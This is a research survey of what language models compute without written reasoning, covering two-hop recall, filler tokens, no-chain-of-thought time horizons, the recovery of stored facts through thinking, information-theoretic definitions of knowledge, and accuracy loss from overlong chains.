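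A model can fail to combine facts in one forward pass even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and pairs each with another person born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of guessing. These models had only general pretraining, while Balesni and colleagues trained finished models on hundreds of two-hop examples, which may explain much of the difference in results.

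*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* used only real facts and, to limit memorized answers, dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the bridge between them was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so the number of hops can't explain the gap. A model's two-hop accuracy therefore means little unless the type of fact is also reported.

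Depth matters when researchers control the training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, as expected from the theory, but the amount of training data needed grew exponentially, so a lack of data may limit a model before a lack of layers does.

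Newer models do better on natural facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few web pages are likely to connect the two. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Gemini 3 Pro's 34% came from prompts with 300 meaningless tokens added after the question. Without them, it answered 18% correctly.

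### Tokens with no content

Filler tokens may be dots, the numbers from 1 to 300 or a list of animals. They are the same for every question, so they can't carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. A model with 60 layers that reads 300 dots before answering still has only 60 layers between question and answer. He and colleagues conclude that filler adds width but not depth. It should help only where the network can work on parts of a problem in parallel, or where it was not using its layers well without filler.

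Early experiments found no gain from having a model write filler before its answer. In the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write only dots before answering, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced written reasoning with periods in commercial models and also saw no benefit. Pfau and colleagues (2024) then showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only if they train on suitable parallelizable problems.

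Recent large models benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two open models questions with and without filler and required an immediate answer. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy without filler and then with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add a given one | 54% → 72% | not reported |
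| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question had no effect, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. To see what happens between the question and the answer, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from the middle of the network through the output layer to see which token it would predict. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but their sum did not, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, much as in the two-hop studies.

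They also transplanted the stored computation at the filler positions from one question into another. On the task with one recalled number, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th place among the model's candidates to about 11th, so the filler positions hold results that affect the answer. On the equations, these results appeared in the same order through the layers as in a pass without filler, but they were spread over more positions, which fits the idea that filler adds width.

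However, filler can improve a model's answers even when the model doesn't use it to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. The gains varied with the model, the task and the kind of filler. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication, the fillers that hurt most with no worked examples in the prompt helped most with 5 or 10. On multiplication without examples, the gain survived when the filler positions could not attend to the question. The model can't have computed anything about the problem at those positions, so the filler may have helped by shifting positions or attention. A gain from filler is good evidence that the immediate answer understated what the model could do, but weaker evidence that the model reasoned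 during the filler.

Repeating the question also raises accuracy in recent models, according to earlier work by Greenblatt (2025) that Baherwani and colleagues cite. This may work a little differently. A token can draw only on the text up to that point, so every token in the second copy can draw on the whole question. When the model processes the number at the start of a sum for the second time, it can take the rest of the problem into account.

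### Measuring in human minutes

Two-hop questions test a narrow range of skills. Hagendorff and Fabi tried to test a wider range with 4,000 items on arithmetic, social, spatial and other reasoning. Each item gives the model an unrelated task and tells it to reply in English if one statement is true and in another language if a different statement is true. The correct reply is never in English, and the choice of language shows the model's conclusion before it can write any reasoning. GPT-4.5 chose the correct language about 75% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 22%.

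Choosing between the two languages at random would score 50%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly staying in English. To check for shortcuts, Hagendorff and Fabi reversed the items so that English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this as a sign that the models reason, but a model that always replied in English would have scored 100%. A more convincing test used increasingly hard sums. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by only 6 points, while several other models lost about 50 or more.

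A more ambitious measure puts models on a scale of human effort. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, working with Redwood Research and others, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge and other areas. Prompts and output formats kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. The result for each model is a time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for questions that the model gets right half the time. If t is the human time for a question and h is the horizon, the method fits a curve of the form

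P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

to the model's results, where b sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At t = h the probability is one half.

Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes. Over the whole period, this horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study, whose method Ward and colleagues borrowed, found that the horizon on agentic software tasks with a chain of thought has doubled about every 182 days. Ward and colleagues find that the two trends diverge after GPT-4, because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

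The human times are the weakest part. They are meant to be averages for people with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had such data, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real times and asked it to estimate the missing ones. If Claude's estimates were all too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grew with difficulty would also distort the trend. The trend stayed roughly the same when they kept only questions with measured times.

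Three minutes of a person's work also can't be converted into a number of steps. A person with a calculator can multiply two six-digit numbers in seconds, which is hard for a model in one pass, but may need much longer to recall an atomic number that the model has stored. Ward and colleagues therefore also measured each task by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. By this measure GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days. Those tokens don't correspond to 1,500 dependent steps in one pass, because much of a chain of thought is restatement and checking, and a wide network can do some of the rest in parallel.

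Memorization raises the horizon, since some benchmarks test recall and a model may have seen a similar question before. Ward and colleagues accept that they are not measuring pure reasoning. The test's unusual format lowers the horizon, because reasoning models are trained to think first and rarely have to answer immediately. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, a fixed list of animals or fruits made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the short answer format, and its multiplication accuracy fell from about 90% to almost zero. He and colleagues replaced the chains of open reasoning models with filler and forced an answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The models got between 13% and 33% right, with the largest model doing best, and lost 52 to 60 points compared with their full chains. Some of that loss may come from the strange input rather than from missing computation, though four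 different ways of erasing the chain gave similar results.

Some of the benchmarks also allow more than one pass. When a task asks for a longer output, early tokens of the answer can carry results to later ones, as a chain of thought would. Ruling out a chain of thought therefore restricts the model somewhat less than limiting it to a single pass.

The same team has since tested GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The team's earlier data ran to April 2026. At a doubling time of 373 days, the horizon should have grown from three minutes to about four in the five months before Astra's release. The team's median forecast was that it would reach seven minutes in 2028.

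The estimate is rough because the tests have become too easy. The post uses 37 of the original benchmarks, 31 with a single-pass answer and 6 with longer output. Astra scores at least 98% on 10 of the 37, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Fitting a curve to success rates requires questions that the model fails, and few of those remain among the longest tasks.

Astra improved most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as following a chain of lookups or computing a hash, which scrambles a number through a fixed series of operations. More serial depth, meaning more steps computed one after another, would produce that pattern, while more parallel computation or better recall would not obviously do so. Astra may run its layers more than once per pass, as The Information has reported. Better training of ordinary layers could also explain part of the improvement, since the small networks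 trained by He and colleagues often did less than their depth allowed.

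## Stored facts that only thinking can recall

In recent tests, even the strongest models needed to think before they could correctly answer many questions that depend on a single stored fact. For example, to name the place where the band Oasis played their first gig, a model only has to recall that it was the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The result is surprising because a single lookup should fit easily into a forward pass, with little need for thinking.

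A model can answer a question like this correctly in three ways. It may recall the fact directly. It may have stored the fact but need a chain of thought to recall it. Or it may never have stored the fact and infer it from others, for instance that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on new bands there in the 1990s. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these cases. When the model answers wrongly, the score also doesn't show whether it never stored the fact or stored it but couldn't recall it.

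### Encoding and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using only a model's answers. Other researchers look for stored facts by training probes on hidden states to rank candidate answers, but that requires access to the network's internals, which companies keep private for their strongest models.

The facts come from Wikipedia, and each one links two entities, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The answer to a direct question is the entity that comes later in the article, as in "Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again?" A reverse question names Paterson, and the answer is the band.

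For each question q, the model gives eight answers and a second model grades them. The question's grade is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

which leaves out answers too vague or evasive to judge. The model passes if g(q) is above 0.5.

A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts designed to resemble its training text. The first gives the article's text up to the missing name, typically about 100 words, and has the model continue it. The second gives the same text followed by the direct question, because chat models are better at answering questions than at continuing documents. Thinking is off for both, since the model might otherwise infer the name instead of reproducing it.

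A model **knows** a fact if it passes four questions without seeing the article's text: a direct question and its reverse, each asked in the article's wording and in everyday wording. Calderon and colleagues measure knowledge both with and without thinking.

The definition therefore allows no thinking tokens for encoding and varies the number for knowledge. The encoding test is easier because of its long prompt and because one success out of two is enough, while knowledge requires four out of four. Suppose a model passed every question with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though no question was harder than any other. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller, but some of the gap between "encoded" and "known" still comes from these different pass requirements.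 The comparison between knowing with and without thinking is not affected, because both use the same four questions.

The benchmark has 2,150 facts, each with four multiple-choice questions in addition to the six prompts described above. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, and collected more than 4 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample, so the choice of grader probably matters little.

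### What thinking recovered

Each row of the table divides the facts into five groups, as percentages of all the facts graded for that model.

| Model | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, never recalled | Not encoded, answered with thinking | Not encoded, not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
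| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Yet without thinking, Gemini failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. (Calderon and colleagues give this range as 25–33% in one place and 26–34% in another.) With thinking, Gemini recalled 58% of these missed facts and GPT-5 recalled 64%. The range across all the models trained to reason was 40–65%.

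As the size of Google's Gemma models increased from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, the share of facts they had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%. The share they had encoded but could not recall, even with thinking, rose from 13% to 32%.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

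Reversed questions show a similar pattern. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", a failure they called the reversal curse. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. But when the models chose from four options instead of producing the answer, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for 9 of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. This is evidence against the explanation that the network stores the link in only one direction, because reverse questions should then be harder in multiple-choice form too.

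Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The encoding prompts ask for the same name as the direct questions, so an analysis of only the encoded facts could favor the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts and found the same pattern.

The definition of knowing is strict, since the model must pass all four questions about a fact. Without thinking, GPT-5 did so for only about 65% of the facts it had encoded. But it passed the direct questions for 82.9% and the reverse ones for 74%, so it must have recalled about 92% in at least one direction. Most of the encoded facts that did not count as known without thinking were therefore facts it could recall in one direction but not the other.

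### The same model with thinking on and off

Some of the same researchers studied why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used three models that can run with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference in its answers must come from how it uses those weights.

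The questions came from two sets of 1,000 each. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected collection of hard factual questions, and EntityQuestions is built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Gekhman and colleagues kept only four of the EntityQuestions templates, which ask for authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. Each has so many possible answers that a blind guess is rarely right.

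They drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. For a question with 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. The score for a model is the average over all questions.

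Plotting pass@k against k helps separate two effects of thinking. If thinking only makes fairly likely answers more likely, the model without thinking will catch up as k grows, because it will eventually sample them too. Previous studies of mathematics and coding often found this pattern when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. But if thinking brings out answers that the model otherwise almost never gives, a gap should remain at large k.

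The gap remained in all three models and on both sets of questions, and in many cases it grew. On SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled Qwen's pass@k at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking expands the boundary of what a model can recall, but whether recalling a stored fact adds to the model's knowledge depends on how one defines knowledge. Pass@k also counts a question as solved even if the model could not tell which of its 100 answers was right.

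The gains did not come mainly from breaking questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. Thinking did not help noticeably more on questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps, though there were too few of these to compare precisely.

### Replacing the chain with meaningless text

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the chain matters by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the original length. The model then answered as if it had written this text itself. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

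One possible reason is that the model works better in thinking mode, perhaps because more of its training took place there. To check, the researchers ran a version with thinking on and only one copy of the sentence. It did worse than the full-length version, so the length of the text matters.

In one example, a model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. It answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. Its reasoning contained no useful facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 after meaningless text of about the same length, but not after a single "Let me think."

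On SimpleQA-Verified, the gain from meaningless text rose, with some fluctuations, up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gain by averaging the relative increase in pass@k over every k from 1 to 100, giving larger values of k more weight.

With real chains, single-attempt accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. These figures exclude a few dozen questions, so they aren't exactly comparable with those for meaningless text, but they suggest that most of the single-attempt gain didn't depend on the chain's content. Measured by pass@k, however, meaningless text of any length fell short of real thinking, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain to the facts in the chain.

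They explain the effect of meaningless text by saying that the extra tokens act as a computational buffer, giving the network room for hidden work. That fits the finding that filler tokens add width, since a wider computation could look up several related facts in parallel. But Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests showed that filler can also help without hidden work, and comparing one copy of a sentence with many copies doesn't show whether hidden work caused the improvement.

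### Related facts, true and invented

Chains of thought for simple questions tend to list candidate answers, plan searches and mention related facts, and they rarely contain deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer. They call this factual priming, after the psychological finding that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

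To test this, they had another model extract the facts from each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains. They deleted any that repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the chain's final answer. Gemini then received the remaining facts either in the prompt with thinking off or in place of the chain with thinking on. Control runs used meaningless text of similar length. In both cases, the facts raised pass@k well above the control. On EntityQuestions, replacing the chain with the list of facts did as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

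The deletions did not remove facts that mentioned the correct name without linking it to the question, so the model might have benefited from just seeing the name. When a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

One example asks for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model named Jitari Malla, which is wrong. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the tenth, Birendra. When the model was given this list without the fact that Birendra was the tenth, it answered correctly with thinking off. When the list was replaced with meaningless text, it named the seventh king. The list clearly helped, but going through the first nine kings to find the tenth is also a way of working out the answer, so this example is somewhere between recall and inference.

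Priming can also hurt, since the model may invent the facts it uses to prime itself. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. When they compared chains for the same question, those with an invented fact still did worse, but by much less.

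Even this comparison doesn't prove that the invented facts cause the errors, because a chain that starts from the wrong person will probably get both the supporting facts and the final answer wrong. Still, Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only the chains whose facts all checked out would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A system that did this would need a search engine at inference time.

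### Training a model to recall

If models store facts that they can't readily recall, further training might help. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found signs that reasoning models don't think as well as they could about factual questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 61.2%, but didn't help it on mathematics problems. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the prompt didn't help with mathematics because reinforcement learning has already taught such models to reason well about it.

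They then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the content of the chain of thought. Accuracy rose to 70.0% on questions held out from training. It also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a dataset based on real Google searches that the model had not trained on. On the harder SimpleQA, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant.

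Reinforcement learning also improves recall without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer immediately, again rewarding correct answers. They removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. The average relative gain across their question sets was about 27%, but accuracy on SimpleQA again did not really improve. The trained models also did better than the original ones did with step-by-step prompting or with a majority vote over 32 answers.

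Measured by pass@k, one or two answers after training did as well as 16 or 32 had before. By k = 256, most of the difference had gone, so the original models could usually produce the same answers if they had enough attempts. This is a form of amortization, with the sampling done during training. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, thinking kept its advantage up to k = 100, though with different models.

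Yang and colleagues also looked at test questions each model had got wrong before training. If the correct answer had turned up in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, the trained model got the question right about 52% of the time. If it had never turned up, the figure was still 6% to 13%. They take this as evidence that some facts were stored but deeply suppressed. It could also mean training made the models better at guessing.

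### Remembering or guessing

Ma and Hewitt raise this possibility about their own results. After training, their model often gave the correct answer early in its chain of thought instead of reasoning more deeply, and they remark that it sometimes seems "to just guess more accurately". If so, a model may have no stored link between a book and its author, but thinking lets it narrow down the candidates by period, country or style and choose the most likely one.

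Thinking could produce more correct answers by luck if it made a model's answers more varied. Calderon and colleagues tested this by checking how consistently each model was right over its eight answers to a question. Among the models trained to reason, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one correct answer and the number with nearly all correct. More variety could explain the first increase but not the second. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to think step by step, did show the pattern expected from luck, with more occasional successes and fewer consistent ones. But this test can't detect educated guesses, because a model may choose the same likeliest candidate all eight times.

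A better test compares facts that a model encoded with facts that it didn't, since a model that guesses well should get some of both right. Thinking recovered only 5–20% of the unencoded facts, compared with 40–65% of the encoded ones. For the strongest models, the figure for unencoded facts rests on very few cases. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 such facts, of which thinking recovered about six. GPT-5 mini had about 360, and thinking recovered 19% of them, compared with 52% of the facts that it had encoded but not recalled directly. If 19% is roughly how often thinking succeeds without a stored fact, guessing accounts for some but not most of the recovery.

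However, the two groups may differ in how easy they are to guess. A name that is easy to guess from a question is even easier to guess from 100 words of the article, so the encoding test may count some guessable facts as stored. Calderon and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't rule out inference. They favor recall because their facts need no complicated deduction, but neither does guessing. Facts from after a model's training would give a cleaner estimate, since the model can't have stored them.

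Their definition of knowing makes guessing harder, because the model has to name both the band from the bassist and the bassist from the band. But GPT-5 could already recall most of its problem facts in one direction, so it needed thinking only for the other. It could propose several bands and recall the bassist of each until one matched. That would be more than a guess but not a plain lookup, because the model would be using a stored fact to answer a question that direct recall misses. It would also explain why thinking nearly closed the gap between direct and reverse questions.

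In the experiment with meaningless text, the gain from repeating "Let me think." can't come from guessing from a written list of candidates, because the phrase mentions none. The network could still weigh candidates in its hidden states, but this is a less plausible explanation on EntityQuestions, where knowing an author's period and country leaves a great many names. The priming experiment is weaker evidence against guessing, because related facts would help a model whether it was guessing or remembering.

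A single chain can look like both guessing and recall. When Ma and Hewitt asked their trained model which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant, its chain moved from Mexico to Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before it returned to Mexico. That looks like guesswork, but the chain also correctly gave the dam's full name, Manuel Moreno Torres, and its location on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, which would be very hard to guess from the question.

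## Whether thinking adds knowledge or only uncovers it

If a model can name the Boardwalk only after thinking, the fact was presumably already in its weights, and thinking uncovered it. A simple argument extends this conclusion to every chain of thought. A model without tools computes its chain from its weights, the prompt and the random numbers that select each token. The weights and the prompt exist before thinking starts, and the random numbers carry no information about the world. So anything the chain reveals about the world was already in the weights or the prompt, and thinking adds no knowledge.

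### The data-processing inequality

The argument relies on a theorem from information theory. The entropy H(Y) of an unknown quantity Y is the average number of bits it takes to state its value. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces that number:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains for someone who has X. According to the data-processing inequality, for any function t,

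I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here X can be the weights and prompt together, Y a fact about the world, and t the process that writes the chain of thought. Using random numbers in that process doesn't change the result, as long as they are independent of Y.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to each stage inside a model. With X for the input alone, T for the model's internal representation of it and Ŷ for the output,

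I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

so each stage can lose information about the right answer but never gain any. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that reasons about a student's misconceptions in algebra. If Z is the misconception, D is the evidence the model has about the student and C is the chain, then

I(Z;C|D) = 0

A student who thinks squaring means doubling and a student who squares correctly will both say that 2² is 4. No chain of thought about that answer can tell them apart, but asking for 3² would, because the first will say 6 and the second 9.

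The argument's first premise is that the chain depends only on weights, prompt and random numbers. That is no longer true if the model receives a new answer from the student or results from a search engine. Choosing among samples can also add information. If a grader with the answer key picks the best of 16 samples, the choice can add up to four bits, because naming one of 16 items takes four bits. A calculator adds no information in this sense, because two numbers already determine their product.

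For a model working alone, the first premise holds, and the theorem isn't in doubt. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that a fixed computation can't create information about the outside world, but points out that a deeper search can still improve access to what fixed data already imply.

The argument's weak premise is its unstated assumption that knowledge is the same thing as mutual information. Let X be the number 8,051 and Y its smallest prime factor. X determines Y, so H(Y|X) is zero before anyone divides anything, and thinking can't reduce it further. By this measure, the model already knew that the answer was 83. But a sheet of paper with 8,051 written on it carries the same information, and nobody would say that the paper knows the factor. Equating knowledge with information brings back logical omniscience, at least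 for mathematics.

### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from a similar puzzle about encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it's useless to someone who can't. They therefore define information relative to a reader with limited abilities.

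A predictive family V is the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes x, or nothing (written ∅), and outputs a probability distribution over Y. The reader must also be free to ignore x, so if any rule in V can output a distribution P, V must contain a rule that outputs P whatever it receives. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the family:

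H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Predictive V-information is the reduction in uncertainty that X gives this reader:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X is either 8,051 or 8,053, with equal probability, and Y is its smallest prime factor, which is 83 for the first and 8,053 for the second. The reader can only test whether a number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and copy a factor written beside it. Neither number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so every rule in V makes the same prediction for both. The best rule gives each answer a probability of one half, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. X therefore provides one bit of mutual information about Y but zero bits of V-information. Now let t be trial division, which writes the factor beside the number. The reader can then copy the factor, so the V-information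 rises from zero to one bit. A chain of thought can likewise increase the V-information available to the forward passes that read it.

Xu and colleagues describe the gain in usable information from processing as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that it is one, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The two papers agree on the mathematics and differ only over what to call the gain.

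V-information can overstate what a particular model knows. It measures how much the best rule in the family V can extract from an input, and, as *Data Checklist* points out, training may not find that rule. If V had included a rule that recognized the number 8,051 on sight, that rule would have supplied the full bit without any division, but a trained network might still have extracted much less.

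### What an agent's own procedure can compute

A definition from logic comes closer to describing a single agent. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, divide an agent's state into its data, ℓ, and an algorithm, A. The agent has implicit knowledge of a statement φ if φ is true in every situation compatible with its state. It has algorithmic knowledge of φ if

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm can also return "No", meaning that the agent does not know φ to be true, or "?" when it can't tell.

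Halpern and colleagues include the algorithm in the agent's state because being able to run a program that gives the right answer isn't knowledge unless the agent can tell which program to use. For example, if one program always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No", one of them is right about whether 8,051 is prime, but an agent could run either without knowing the answer. Similarly, a language model can output any sequence of digits, including the factors of a very large number, but this is evidence of knowledge only if its own procedure would select those factors.

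They also require the algorithm to finish within one round, so a longer computation must be spread over successive states. A language model fits this well if each forward pass counts as one round. Each token it writes joins its data, so the next pass starts from a different state. At first the model may return "?" for the statement that 83 divides 8,051, but after writing out the division it can return "Yes". Its implicit knowledge has not changed, because a mathematical truth holds in every situation, but its algorithmic knowledge has grown.

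The definition of algorithmic knowledge doesn't require the algorithm to be correct. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent has implicit knowledge of the statement and "No" only when it doesn't. They accept that without soundness the definition describes belief rather than knowledge. Language models often give wrong answers, so the definition needs an extra condition when applied to them.

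*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the definition to algorithms that use random numbers and sometimes make mistakes. In one example, Alice has a number and picks another at random to test whether hers is prime. A prime number always passes the test, and any other number passes at most half the time, so it would pass ten independent tests at most once in 1,024 tries. Ten tests would almost certainly show that 8,051 isn't prime, without finding its factors, 83 and 97. The random numbers contain no information about 8,051, but they help Alice compute something she already knew implicitly. Passing the test is only evidence that a number is prime, and how far she should trust it also depends on how likely the number was to be prime in the first place.

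In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Soysal adds the missing correctness condition. On this account, an agent knows something if she can easily and correctly compute that it's true, and so can make her actions depend on it. "Easily" implies a limit on inference, but the definition doesn't specify it.

### When longer chains stop helping

A larger thinking budget can't hurt an ideal reader, who can ignore the extra thinking. In Xu and colleagues' terms, adding rules to V never raises H_V(Y|X). A trained model has no such guarantee, because the extra text may lead it to change a right answer.

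On easier problems, the benefit of thinking can run out quickly. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K (school word problems) was already flat at 256 thinking tokens, the smallest budget tested. On AIME, a much harder math competition, accuracy never stabilized because some chains of reasoning never reached a conclusion. The paper infers that the answers to the easier problems are "effectively determined" within 256 tokens. But accuracy can stay flat while some answers turn right and others turn wrong, so flat accuracy doesn't show that individual answers were fixed.

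Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of each chain more directly. They added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early and cut the chain off when it reached the token limit. On 60 AIME problems, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights got 28.2% right with 500 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

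The rise is much better supported than the fall. On 60 problems, the final drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also report that from about 7,000 tokens on, answers change more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but these counts don't fit their accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens on, they count 61 answers turning wrong and 43 turning right, which should lower accuracy, yet accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9% between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

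Other studies report larger losses. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly probed six models for their answers as they reasoned. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after measured accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell by 5.6 to 13.4 points, depending on the model. Some of that loss is probably an artifact of choosing the highest of many noisy measurements, because a later measurement will usually be lower even if the true accuracy is constant.

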